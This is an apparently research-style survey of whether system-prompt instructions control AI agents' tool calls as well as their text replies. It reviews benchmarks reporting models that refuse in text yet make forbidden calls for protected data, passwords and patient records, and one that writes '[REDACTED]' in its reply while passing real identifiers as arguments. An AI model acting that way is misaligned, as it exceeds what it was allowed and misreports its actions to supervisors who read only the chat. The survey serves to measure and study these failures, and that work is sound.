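# Do Natural-Language Instructions Govern Tool Calls and Other Structured Actions?

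## From a written instruction to a tool call

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can take actions, such as sending an email, changing a booking, editing a file or paying out money. The people who deploy agents mostly instruct them in ordinary prose, but an agent acts by producing structured output, such as a function name with values or a piece of code, which other software executes. How far the instructions control this output, and whether they control it less than they control the agent's written replies, is an empirical question. It matters most when a written rule is the only check on whether a request leads to a payment.

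### A refund of $180

Take an invented online shop. Its operator gives the model a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, and one line of it reads: "Refunds above $100 need a manager's approval." The operator also connects a tool, a function in the shop's own software that pays refunds. The model never receives the function itself, only a schema, which is a machine-readable description of it. In the layout that Anthropic's *Define tools* prescribes, the schema for the refund tool might look like this:

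```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Pays money back to the customer for one order.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Order number"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "Refund in US dollars"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

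The tool has two parameters, `order_id` and `amount`. The values that the model fills in for them are the arguments. Now a customer writes that a coat arrived torn and asks for $180 back, and the model emits this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": {"order_id": "A-2291", "amount": 180}
}
```

This is a tool call, and it breaks the rule because no manager has approved the request. The model could instead have replied in text that a manager must look at the request, or called a second tool, such as `request_approval`, if the shop had built one.

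The shop's application makes the payment, not the model. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a five-step loop: the application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, the model returns a call, the application runs the function, the application sends the result back, and the model writes a final reply or makes further calls. The payment goes out at the third step, which is also the last point where the shop's own code could stop it.

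A single response can contain both text and a tool call. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model tells the user it will help, then immediately calls a weather lookup. The shop's agent could therefore tell the customer that a manager has to approve the refund and, in the same response, issue the call for $180. Text replies and structured actions are two channels, or forms in which a model's output takes effect, and a supervisor who reads only the chat doesn't see the tool call.

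### How a model writes a call

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on everything before it. It produces tool calls the same way. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the Harmony response format shows this for gpt-oss, the company's open-weight models. The serving software rewrites each schema in a syntax close to the programming language TypeScript, with the prose descriptions as comments above the fields, and puts the result into the prompt below the operator's instructions. To call a function, the model writes a header that names the function as recipient, usually a marker for the data type, then the arguments in JSON (a plain-text notation for named values), and finally a token that ends the call. At that token, the software stops generation and handles the call. A text reply has a different header and a different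 final token.

Anthropic's API likewise assembles one long system prompt from formatting instructions, the tool definitions and the operator's text. The same model writes both the reply to the customer and the tool call, with no separate action module, so the sentence about managers is still part of its input when it writes the digits after `"amount":`.

Any difference between the channels must therefore be learned or come from the format. Learning is a plausible source because models learn the call syntax in training, and that training may have rewarded making correct calls far more often than withholding calls. The format might also matter by itself. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) found that ten models chose the right tools 87.5% of the time when they answered with a plain yes-or-no list and 69.1% of the time with JSON calls, though none of those tools took arguments.

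Developers can also create a difference by using an option in both companies' APIs that forces the model to make a call. Anthropic implements it by writing the start of the model's answer, so no explanation or reasoning comes before the call. Several of its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, reject the option. If an experimenter forces `issue_refund` on a model that accepts the option, the model cannot obey a rule against that call, so the call is not evidence that the model ignored the rule.

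### What a rule can cover, and where it can sit

"Follow the refund policy" bundles together several decisions, and a model may respect the policy in one and breach it in another.

| Decision | A rule the shop might write | A breach |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call | No refunds on gift cards | Any refund call for a gift card |
| Which function | Give store credit for late returns | `issue_refund` in place of `issue_credit` |
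| Which argument values | Never refund more than the customer paid | `amount: 180` on a $150 order |
| In what order | Look up the order before refunding it | The refund first, the lookup afterwards |
| What code to write | Scripts must skip orders over a year old | A loop with no date check |

Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025) give real examples of the first two in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*. They read conversations from τ-bench, a simulated airline and retail service desk, with the 2024 model GPT-4o as the agent. In one retail task, the agent tried to exchange an office chair and a pet bed although the order no longer had the status "delivered", which the store's policy requires for an exchange. They also describe agents that treat a request for an exchange as a simple return and so call the wrong function. In the log, that error looks like a breach of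 policy, but the agent may have misread the customer rather than ignored a rule. Studies that count only wrong calls cannot distinguish between these causes.

Rules about the order of calls are easy to break by accident, because many models can return several calls in one turn. If a model returns `request_approval` and `issue_refund` together, the agent has asked for approval without waiting for the answer, even though each call is correct on its own. Similarly, two $90 refunds on one order can each be within the refund limit while their total exceeds it.

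When a tool call contains code, the rule has to apply to the code inside the call. OpenAI lets developers define tools that take free text, such as Python, instead of named arguments. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares ordinary JSON calls with a setup in which the model makes exactly one call, containing a Python script that imports the functions and runs them. In the shop, such a script could loop over forty orders and pay forty refunds, though the outer call would have only one argument, a string of code. For agents that write software, the code is also the product, and the rules concern its style and contents as much as its effects.

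The operator can put a rule in several places. OpenAI advises developers to use the system prompt to describe when, and when not, to use each function. Anthropic recommends putting this information in the tool's description. It advises writing at least three or four sentences and calls the description by far the most important factor in how well tools work. A narrower rule can go in the description of a single parameter, such as "Refund in US dollars; above 100 only with a manager's approval." The user's message can also contain instructions, which may conflict with the operator's. For example, a customer can write that the manager has already agreed. For gpt-oss, OpenAI ranks the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything that a tool returns.

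Coding agents can also get instructions from a context file, which they load from the project folder at the start of a session. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, an open format for such files. Its sample file includes instructions for running the tests and a request for single quotes and no semicolons. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses its own version, CLAUDE.md, which is delivered as a user message directly after the system prompt, so experiments with context files do not exactly test system prompts. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends keeping it under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence. For anyone who needs a guarantee, it recommends a hook, a small program that can block a call regardless of the model's output.

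### Constrained decoding

One part of a tool call does come with a guarantee, and it is easy to mistake it for control over the action. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the technique, constrained decoding. The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that define every valid output. After each token it works out which tokens could validly come next, and it sets the probability of all the others to zero. If the model gives token *t* the probability *p(t)*, and *A* is the set of allowed tokens, then the software samples each token in *A* with probability

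*p(t)* / Σ *p(s)*, summed over all *s* in *A*,

and never samples a token outside it. On OpenAI's test of complex schemas, training alone brought GPT-4o's outputs into line with the schema 93% of the time; with the constraint the figure was 100%.

The formula also shows that the method cannot change the relative probabilities of allowed tokens, because dividing by a common sum preserves the ratio between them. After `"amount":` the grammar rules out a letter or a closing bracket, but it allows both 180 and 90. If 180 was much more probable than 90 before the mask, it remains so by the same ratio afterwards. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* likewise guarantees the form of the call. The name will belong to a real tool, and a booking for two people will contain the number 2 where an unconstrained model might have written "two". OpenAI acknowledges that the values inside a well-formed object can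 still be wrong.

With OpenAI, the shop could write its limit into the schema. The subset of JSON Schema that OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* supports includes a `maximum` for numbers, and setting it to 100 makes the call for $180 impossible. Anthropic's grammar does not support numerical limits. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, most of the company's software helpers move such a limit from the schema to the field's description, where it is prose again, but a helper that validates responses still checks the result against the original limit.

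Even where the software enforces it, a $100 cap is a different rule from the shop's. It blocks a $180 refund that a manager has approved, and it allows two refunds of $90. The schema can't check whether a manager has approved a refund, because that information is outside the call. The shop could sensibly check for approval in the code behind `issue_refund`, and OpenAI recommends moving work from the model into code wherever possible. But the code would then enforce the limit, so we couldn't use the absence of overpayments to judge how well the instruction in the prompt controls the agent.

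### Instructions and trained habits

The refund rule reaches the model only through the prompt. Training could not have supplied this shop's threshold, and if the operator changes $100 to $200, the correct behaviour changes with it. By contrast, the developer trained the model to refuse to help build a weapon, and that habit is present even when the system prompt is empty. Safety refusals, unlike the shop's rule about managers, can also bypass the grammar. Anthropic lets Claude's safety refusals override the schema, and OpenAI returns refusals in a separate field.

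Trained habits can differ from one part of a model's output to another. OpenAI warns that it did not train the written reasoning of gpt-oss to the same safety standards as the final answer, and tells developers not to show that reasoning to users. Similarly, a model could be well trained to refuse in text but poorly trained to refuse in tool calls. A model that declines a harmful request in words and then makes the harmful call would be a serious example of this. It would not settle whether an instruction in a system prompt governs tool calls, because the prompt may not have contained such an instruction.

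The effects of a prompt cannot always be cleanly separated from the effects of training. Models learn to follow system prompts during training, so every effect of a prompt depends partly on training. Operators also write rules that duplicate trained habits, such as "never assist with anything illegal". If a model then behaves well, either the rule or the training could be the cause. A control run without the rule can distinguish them. If the behaviour stays the same, it did not depend on the rule.

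### A strong claim and a weak one

People who doubt that prose governs actions may be making a strong claim or a narrower one. The strong claim is that prose has no effect, so the operator could delete or reverse the refund rule and the agent would go on making the same calls at the same rate. That is hard to reconcile with how tools work, since a tool's description is prose and the model selects tools by it. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* also says that the system prompt can steer whether the model calls a tool or answers directly. This is a vendor's guidance, not an experiment, but it would have to be false for the strong claim to hold in general. The narrower claim, that prose can prompt an action but cannot hold one back when the customer is asking for it, is harder to dismiss.

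The weak claim is that written instructions control actions less than they control text, so testing it requires compliance rates for both. If an agent follows the refund rule in 80% of its calls, that supports the claim if the same model follows the rule in 95% of its text replies, and counts against it if the text figure is 70%. Some rules are hard to compare this way. The $100 limit applies to both calls and text, since a text reply can promise a forbidden refund. But "Look up the order before refunding it" has no obvious counterpart in text, because a reply to a customer doesn't perform a lookup that could happen out of order.

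## How to measure whether an instruction reaches the action

Researchers have compared what models write with what they do in several ways, and the resulting percentages are not interchangeable. Most of these percentages concern forbidden calls, which are tool calls that break a rule the experimenters set before the test. Text–tool divergence occurs when a model refuses a request in text but makes a forbidden call for it, in the same run or a matched one.

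### Four measures

Let *N* be the number of runs, *R* the number in which the model refuses in text, and *RF* the number in which it refuses and also makes a forbidden call.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Joint rate | *RF* / *N* |
| Conditional rate | *RF* / *R* |
| Matched rate | chat refusals whose twin run with tools contains a forbidden call / all chat refusals |
| Verbal minus actual compliance | share of runs in which the model agrees to a rule − share in which it obeys |

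The joint and conditional rates can differ widely on the same data. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) asked six models for protected data and gave them tools that could fetch it. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused in 266 of about 756 runs, and 211 of those refusals came with a forbidden call. The conditional rate is 211/266, or 79.3%, and the joint rate is 211/756, or about 28%. A supervisor who takes a refusal in the chat to mean that the model made no forbidden call needs the conditional rate, because that inference would be wrong about four times out of five here. The joint rate measures how often the text and the action diverge across all runs, but it can be low simply because the model rarely refuses.

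A third denominator is the number of runs with a forbidden call. GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in about 84% of the runs, and roughly a third of those also included a refusal. *Lumen-bench* (2026) uses a similar denominator, the cases in which a model made a substantive call, and reports that 8.57% of them paired a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection. For Llama 4 Scout, the figure is 137 of 272 cases (50%), or 137 of 231 (59%) if only harmful actions are counted. None of these figures is comparable to the 79.3%.

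Cartagena and Teixeira score the model's final reply, which comes after all its tool calls, so a model may query the records, read them, and then decline to pass them on. The query still broke the rule, but the model may not yet have decided to refuse when it made the call.

The matched rate avoids this problem by taking the refusal from a separate conversation without tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used it on five open-weight models, with 384 matched harmful requests each. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to a forbidden call when the model had tools. However, the matched prompts differ in wording, because only the tool version explicitly mentions tools. Chance also contributes to the rate. A model that refuses each request 80% of the time and complies otherwise, with or without tools, would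 have a matched rate of 20%. Running each request a second time in chat would show how much of the rate is due to chance.

The last measure compares a model's promise, rather than its refusal, with its actions. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, subtracts the share of sessions in which a model obeys a procedure from the share in which it agrees to. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to open files one at a time in all ten sessions but did so in none, a gap of 100 percentage points. Because the measure subtracts averages, it can miss mismatches within individual runs. For example, a model that agrees in half its runs and obeys only in the other half scores zero. The measure also adds little information when models always agree. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), all three models committed to full compliance in every run, so their gaps of 2.9% to 6.2% are just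 the rates at which they broke the rule. Nor does the measure compare adherence (the share of applicable cases in which the model obeys an instruction) between text and tool calls, because agreeing to a rule about tool calls is different from following a rule in text.

### Runs without a call

A model that makes no tool calls makes no forbidden ones. Its safety score therefore depends on its calling rate, the share of runs in which it calls any tool at all. If *c* is the calling rate and *s* is the share of safe runs among those with a call, then

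safe rate = (1 − *c*) + *c* × *s*.

Under a neutral system prompt, the six models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested had these rates:

| Model | Safe, all runs | No call at all | Safe, runs with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 74% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 22% | 11% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 14% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 7% | 14% |

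Counting only runs with a tool call narrows the range from 21–80% to 11–24%. For Claude, the formula gives 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.24 = 0.80, so nearly all of its lead comes from runs in which it made no tool calls.

Treating the last column as the corrected figure can be just as misleading. For many of these requests the right response was to make no call, and the filter excludes exactly the runs in which the model did that. When the system prompt told GPT-5.2 to check authorization first, its safe rate rose from 31% to 73%, but the rate among runs with a call rose only from 11% to 15%. The instruction worked mainly by stopping calls altogether, so the filtered figures leave out most of its effect.

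To distinguish obedience from a general tendency not to use tools, a test must include requests that the model should carry out. Gupta and colleagues found that Command R called a tool on 11% of harmful requests, and all of those runs were unsafe. It called a tool on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. Command R therefore tends not to call tools in general, but it called them even less often when the request was harmful.

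Calling rates also distort comparisons outside safety. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) examines how much rewording the prompt changes the measured difference between two models. With a plain-text calling format, rewording changed how often models called the tool, and in 10 of 12 pairs the difference changed more than in the reference setup. When the prompt already contained the tool's report, so models had no call to make, this happened in no pairs.

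### Reading the decision from prose

The text needs scoring as well as the action, and bad scoring can make a gap appear between them where none exists. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) showed this with poker. Language models played every seat at a simulated Texas Hold'em table, and the simulator had a reference action for each decision. The reference compares equity, roughly the player's chance of winning, with pot odds, the amount needed to call divided by the pot after the call. The player should fold if equity is below pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above, and otherwise call.

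Three models each played 200 hands. In one of the four seats, the model reasoned step by step, wrote its decision on a separate tagged line, and then gave its action in JSON for the simulator to execute. Wang used two programs to identify the stated decision, then compared each result with the action. One program inferred the decision from the last matching phrase in the reasoning, such as "should raise" or "best to call". The other read the tagged line.

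| Model | Disagreement, guessed from prose | Disagreement, read from the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% (interval 20.7–33.1) | 0.7% (0.4–1.2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% (18.0–26.6) | 1.8% (0.9–3.5) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few readable cases | 1.4% (0.9–2.2) |

Players that think aloud mention several options before settling on one, and the phrase program often picked the wrong option. It found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses, whereas the tag was readable in 95%. DeepSeek-Reasoner puts its reasoning in a separate field, so the phrase program had almost no text to search, and only 62% of the model's responses contained a tag.

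The two Haiku figures come from different sets of decisions. The widths of their intervals imply about 200 decisions for the first and well over a thousand for the second. The Flash-Lite figures fit a single set of about 440 decisions and show a nearly equally steep drop, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain the result. A more important limit is that the model writes the tag shortly before the JSON, so the 0.7% measures how reliably Haiku carries out a decision it has just put into one word. An operator's rule usually appears much earlier in the context, and the model first has to work out how it applies to the case.

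Wang tested that earlier step in a separate run of 150 hands, in which Haiku had to write down its equity estimate, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. Haiku matched the reference in 62.1% of 1,928 readable decisions. Of the 653 errors that Wang could interpret, 37.8% involved a bad equity estimate, 28.8% were close calls, and 33.4% were misapplications, in which Haiku stated the rule correctly and then decided against it. In one case it wrote an equity of 0.42, pot odds of 0.167 and the instruction to raise if equity exceeded pot odds by 0.05. The equity was above the resulting threshold of 0.217, so the rule required a raise, but Haiku decided to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

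Of the 218 misapplications, 99.5% were too cautious, which is hard to explain as bad arithmetic. A prompt that told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions and raised agreement with the reference from 60.6% to 68.8%. The pattern is not universal, since misapplication accounted for only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's interpretable errors. When Haiku departed from its rule, it did so between its reasoning and its stated decision, before it wrote any JSON.

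In Wang's main experiment, another seat had a poker rule in its system prompt, which did not reliably improve play. With the rule instead of a minimal prompt, Haiku's agreement with the reference rose from 53.1% to 54.6%, while Flash-Lite's fell from 55.9% to 49.3%. These scores don't show whether the models followed the rule, because the reference was stricter than the prompt. The prompt told the model to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded pot odds, but the reference required a raise once the margin passed 0.05, so a model that called with a strong hand was marked wrong for a move its prompt allowed.

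### Judging an action and carrying it out

Some researchers ask a model about an action and then let it act. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models the same 48 scenarios in both forms. In a typical scenario, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent must decide whether it may permanently delete one without checking. In the offline version, the model reads a proposed tool call and chooses whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. In the tool-loop version, it gets the scenario as a task, with 15 simulated tools and up to three turns.

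All ten models stopped to ask less often in the loop than offline. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of its offline judgements, but only 4.2% of its loop runs ended with a question to the user. In the loop, the model didn't see the proposed action and had to construct its own. The response format was also different, and permission was never mentioned, although the model could always ask the user. Pochampally therefore doesn't attribute the drop to any one of these differences. Changes in format alone can have effects of this size. Across five equivalent ways of posing the offline question, the share of cases in which GPT-OSS-20B chose to act varied by up to 52.5 points.

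*DelegationBench* also tests judgement more than obedience, because its 48 scenarios contain no written rule on when to ask. When Pochampally supplied an explicit policy, the three models tested chose correctly between acting and asking 97–100% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of case.

An experimenter can separate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) tests eight models on harmful requests, changing the setup in steps from ordinary chat to tool use. All eight refused less in the final step than in ordinary chat. Showing them the tools while still requiring an answer in English prose accounted for 35–88% of the drop. An experimenter who compared only chat and tool use would have attributed that part to the act of calling a tool.

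Actions are also hard to score. In the tool loop, a strict check that every argument matched the expected value accepted 600 of 1,011 calls to the right tool. Two human reviewers who examined a sample estimated that 94% and 96% of such calls did what they were meant to do. The check rejected calls mostly for differences in formatting. Scoring arguments this strictly and text replies leniently would make instructions appear to control arguments less well than text replies, whether or not they do.

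Models' choices can differ from their stated principles even when no tools are involved. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had ten models fill in a standard questionnaire about values such as security, achievement and benevolence. The models then faced 3,000 dilemmas drawn from Reddit posts and chose between options that each expressed a different value. The correlation between the values they endorsed and the values they chose was only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 human participants.

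Both halves of that study consist of text answers, so a switch to tool calls can't explain the weak correlation. Rating an abstract statement and choosing among four concrete options are different tasks, so the correlation could be weak without hypocrisy. If a model's stated values didn't match its tool calls, researchers would need to compare that mismatch with the one between two kinds of text before attributing it to the tool calls.

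### One rule in two channels

To test the weak claim for ordinary instructions, an experimenter can take one rule that applies equally to text and to arguments, and run each channel with and without it. Suppose the shop's rule is "Round every refund down to whole dollars." In the text runs, a customer asks how much money they would get back, and the model answers in a sentence. In the tool runs, the model calls `issue_refund`, and the experimenter checks the `amount`. If 40% of the test orders come to whole dollars anyway, a model that has never seen the rule will comply with it 40% of the time. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

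| | Without the rule | With the rule | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reply | 40% | 95% | +55 points |
| Argument | 40% | 70% | +30 points |

The share of the effect that carries over is

(70 − 40) / (95 − 40) = 30/55 ≈ 55%.

In this example, the rule changed the arguments, so the strong claim is false, but it changed them less than it changed the text, so the weak claim is true.

The runs without the rule are essential for measuring how much the rule changed adherence. Suppose the baselines had been 90% in text and 20% in arguments. With the same final figures of 95% and 70%, the rule would have added 5 points in text and 50 in arguments. The weak claim would then fail, even though adherence was still higher in text.

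Percentage points can mislead near 100%, so it helps to check the ratio on a second scale. In the main example, the rule multiplies the odds of compliance by 28.5 in text and by 3.5 in arguments. Comparing the logarithms of those factors, 37% of the effect carries over, rather than the 55% measured in percentage points. The effect is weaker in arguments on both scales, but by different amounts. Small experiments also give imprecise estimates of the ratio. With 100 independent runs in each of the four cells, the 95% interval around 55% would run from roughly 28% to 81%.

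If the model makes no call, there is no `amount` to check, so the experimenter has to report how often the model calls the tool with and without the rule. It would also help to add a condition in which the model writes the same JSON in an ordinary reply that no software executes. If adherence falls there too, the cause is the format rather than the output taking effect.

No published study appears to run all four cells with a single rule, but several come close. *CCTU* (2026) limits both tool calls and final replies, but in different ways, such as a maximum number of calls and a maximum reply length. *MultiVerse* (2026), which tests agents on delegated tasks, also compares different rules. Its highest violation rates include those for instructions about the content and format of replies, when to ask for clarification, and which procedures to follow. This is weak evidence because the rules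 may differ in difficulty, but it does not suggest that instructions are easier to follow in text than in tool calls.

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) mainly study conflicts between instructions. They keep the wording of each instruction fixed, test each one alone as a control, and score every reply with code. Their tasks cover both channels, from the choice of tool to the spelling of field names in the output, but with a separate instruction for each. In tool and file-writing tasks, an operator's policy lost to a competing instruction more often when the policy was in the system message than when the same text came first as a labelled user message. This held for all 14 models, so a two-channel experiment should keep the rule in the same place throughout.

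*AgentLeak* (2026) tracks one kind of violation, leaks of private data, across several channels. In 41.7% of 4,979 runs by teams of agents, the final output leaked no private data, but the agents had exposed some in messages to each other or in stored memory. Those two channels are internal text rather than tool calls, and the leak rates don't show how much a rule changes the agents' behavior.

A control experiment in the appendix to *DelegationBench* comes closest to measuring whether an instruction reaches the action. Three models applied the same written rule to the same facts, once by giving an eligibility label and once by making or withholding a tool call.

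| Model | Correct as a label | Correct as an action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 97.3% |

None of the models attempted a call that the policy did not authorize. The differences between the channels are small and go in both directions, which is evidence against the weak claim when rules are short and explicit and all the relevant facts are supplied. However, Pochampally ran no condition without the rule, and the answer options differed between the two tasks. Every score was above 97%, which left little room for a difference to appear, so a sharper test would need rules that these models sometimes break in text.

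## Requests refused in text and carried out by tool call

Most experiments that compare text with tool calls use harmful requests, such as a demand for a patient's confidential file, so they mainly measure how well refusals learned in training carry over to tool calls. They test the effect of an instruction only where the experimenters also change the prompt.

An early study, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025), collected 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser. It found that models which refused harmful instructions as chatbots did not refuse them as agents. Agents built on GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, attempted 98 and 63 of the tasks, respectively. For those counts, people had rewritten the requests to get past refusals, so the results combine the effects of the browser and the rewriting.

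### The GAP benchmark

In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. Each model had a role, such as research assistant at a law firm, and four or five simulated tools that returned invented records. Each field had seven harmful scenarios. Some asked outright for restricted data, while others used a claim of authority, a fake emergency or a role-play. Two legitimate requests per field served as controls. Cartagena and Teixeira removed 76 failed runs, leaving 17,420.

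The system prompt came in three versions. The neutral one told the model to use its tools to help the user. The second added three sentences telling it to check authorization before any call, to leave sensitive personal data alone unless it had explicit permission, and to "explain why you cannot comply rather than proceeding with tool calls". The third told it to call the relevant tools before responding. A run counted as safe if the model attempted no forbidden call.

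| Model | Safe, neutral prompt | Safe, safety instruction | Safe, tools encouraged | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 points |

Changing a few sentences in the system prompt moved safe rates by 21 to 57 points, and the safety instruction alone raised them by 15 to 42 points. All six of those increases remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that prose has no effect on actions. Because the safety instruction asked models to hold back, its effect also counts against the narrower claim that prose can prompt an action but cannot prevent one.

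The users' wording mattered much less. Half the requests named the tool to call, and half described only the goal. This made a significant difference only for GPT-5.2, of about 10 points, so users naming the tool does not fully explain the forbidden calls.

DeepSeek seems to contradict the pattern, since encouragement to use tools raised its safe rate from 21% to 50%. Most of the increase came from runs in which it didn't call a tool at all. The share of these runs rose from 7% to 35%, and the average number of calls per run fell from 3.4 to 1.8. If its safe rate among runs with a call had stayed at the neutral prompt's 14%, the extra runs without a call would still have produced about 24 of the 29 points. Cartagena and Teixeira don't know why a prompt in favour of tools made this model avoid them. The prompt clearly affected the model's actions, but it did the opposite of what was intended,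 so an operator can't assume that an instruction with a large effect has the intended effect.

### The 219 remaining cases

Cartagena and Teixeira found that even with the safety instruction, models refused in text but attempted a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the runs under this prompt. All six models did this at least once. A forbidden call preceded 1.0% of Claude's refusals and 31.3% of DeepSeek's. When the prompt encouraged tool use, the rate was 7.2% for Claude and between 34% and 79% for the other models.

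Based on the safe rates, the six models attempted forbidden calls in roughly 1,600 runs under the safety instruction, and only about one in seven of those runs also contained a refusal. In the rest, the model broke the instruction without refusing in its final reply, so its text and tool calls did not conflict in this sense.

Since the benchmark scores only the last reply, the model may have decided to refuse only after seeing the data in some of the 219 cases. Cartagena and Teixeira point out that 167 of the cases involve exactly one forbidden call, which they find hard to explain as exploration. But the simulated tools return all their data regardless of the query, so a model would need only one call to see the data before deciding.

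The definition of a forbidden call is also strict. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads data counts as forbidden. The tool descriptions warn that the data are sensitive, and the predicates flagged only 3.8% of runs with legitimate requests (14.2% for DeepSeek). However, the safety instruction allows access with "explicit permission" and doesn't specify who can give it. In some scenarios the user claims to be a senior partner or to have administrator access. A model that accepts such a claim has made a serious mistake, but it may still be applying the instruction.

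The base prompt may have encouraged attempts as well. All three versions included an instruction to read the reason and adjust if a call was denied, which implies that some software checks the calls. In one run, Claude identified the user's role-play as an attempt to manipulate it and listed reasons not to cooperate. It then decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and tried to read four production passwords and keys. The software blocked those calls. An operator whose tools have no such checks would want to state that in the prompt.

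GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply while passing the real Social Security numbers or passwords as tool-call arguments. Cartagena and Teixeira regard this as the clearest sign that text and tool calls depend on partly separate decisions. A more ordinary explanation for some cases is that a lookup requires the real number and a reply doesn't.

### Blocked calls

Cartagena and Teixeira ran every scenario with no monitoring, with silent logging, and with software that blocked forbidden calls. Under the neutral prompt, blocking reduced the share of runs in which private data reached the final reply, by 6 points (Claude) to 31 points (GLM). But it didn't measurably reduce attempts. No model's safe rate differed by more than 4.5 points between blocked and unmonitored runs, and none of the differences was significant, though the test could have missed effects smaller than 10 to 13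 points.

The design made a deterrent effect almost impossible to find. A model could learn about the block only when the software denied a call, and the software denied exactly the calls that the benchmark defines as forbidden, so by then the run already counted as unsafe. Each run was also a fresh conversation, so nothing carried over to the next. The results therefore show that blocking doesn't prevent a first attempt by a model with no warning of it. Cartagena and Teixeira leave the question of whether a denial stops further attempts for later work, though they have noticed some models giving up after a denial and others retrying with different tools.

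### The same request in chat and with tools

The GAP benchmark scores the text and tool calls from a single run, and every run includes tools. Gupta and colleagues incorrectly describe it as posing each request twice, once in plain chat. Their own benchmark, *Behavior Beyond Text*, includes separate chat runs. It has 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, arranged in groups of three: a chat version of a request, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure on the model. Half the groups contain harmless requests.

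The rules are narrower than in GAP because they check the arguments. For example, they forbid a call to the patient-record tool when the model sets the parameter for protected health information to true, and they can forbid an order because its approval field is empty. The rules flagged only 1.4–3.4% of each model's runs on harmless requests.

The table's middle columns show how often requests led to a forbidden call under normal tool prompts, split by whether the model had refused the request in chat. The figures for requests it had not refused are calculated from the published rates.

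| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden call, if refused in chat | Forbidden call, if not refused in chat | Forbidden call under pressure, if refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% | 10% |

The two middle columns show that all five models made fewer forbidden calls on requests they refused in chat, so refusal carries over to tool calls to some extent. For Llama, refusal in chat cut the rate of forbidden calls by more than half, but for Qwen it lowered the rate only from 62% to 52%. Added pressure increased the divergence between chat and tool calls only for Qwen and Mistral, so most of the divergence was already present under normal prompts.

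In one published transcript, a user asked Gemma to pull a patient's full record quietly, without an access request. Gemma replied that it could not do this without a proper request, cited privacy law, and asked for the patient's ID so that it could use the tool. In the same response, it called the tool with the invented ID 12345 and requested protected health information. In another transcript, Gemma declined, offered to demonstrate how it would use a search tool, and wrote that it had only "simulated" the call, but the log contains a real call. The model may have meant this as an example that the surrounding program treated as a call. If so, the action would be just as harmful, but the cause would be confusion about the format rather than disregard for its own refusal.

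Gupta and colleagues also varied the system prompt, and this part of their study tests instructions. The table shows what share of the requests refused in chat led to a forbidden call when tools were available.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety reminders | Tools encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
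| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

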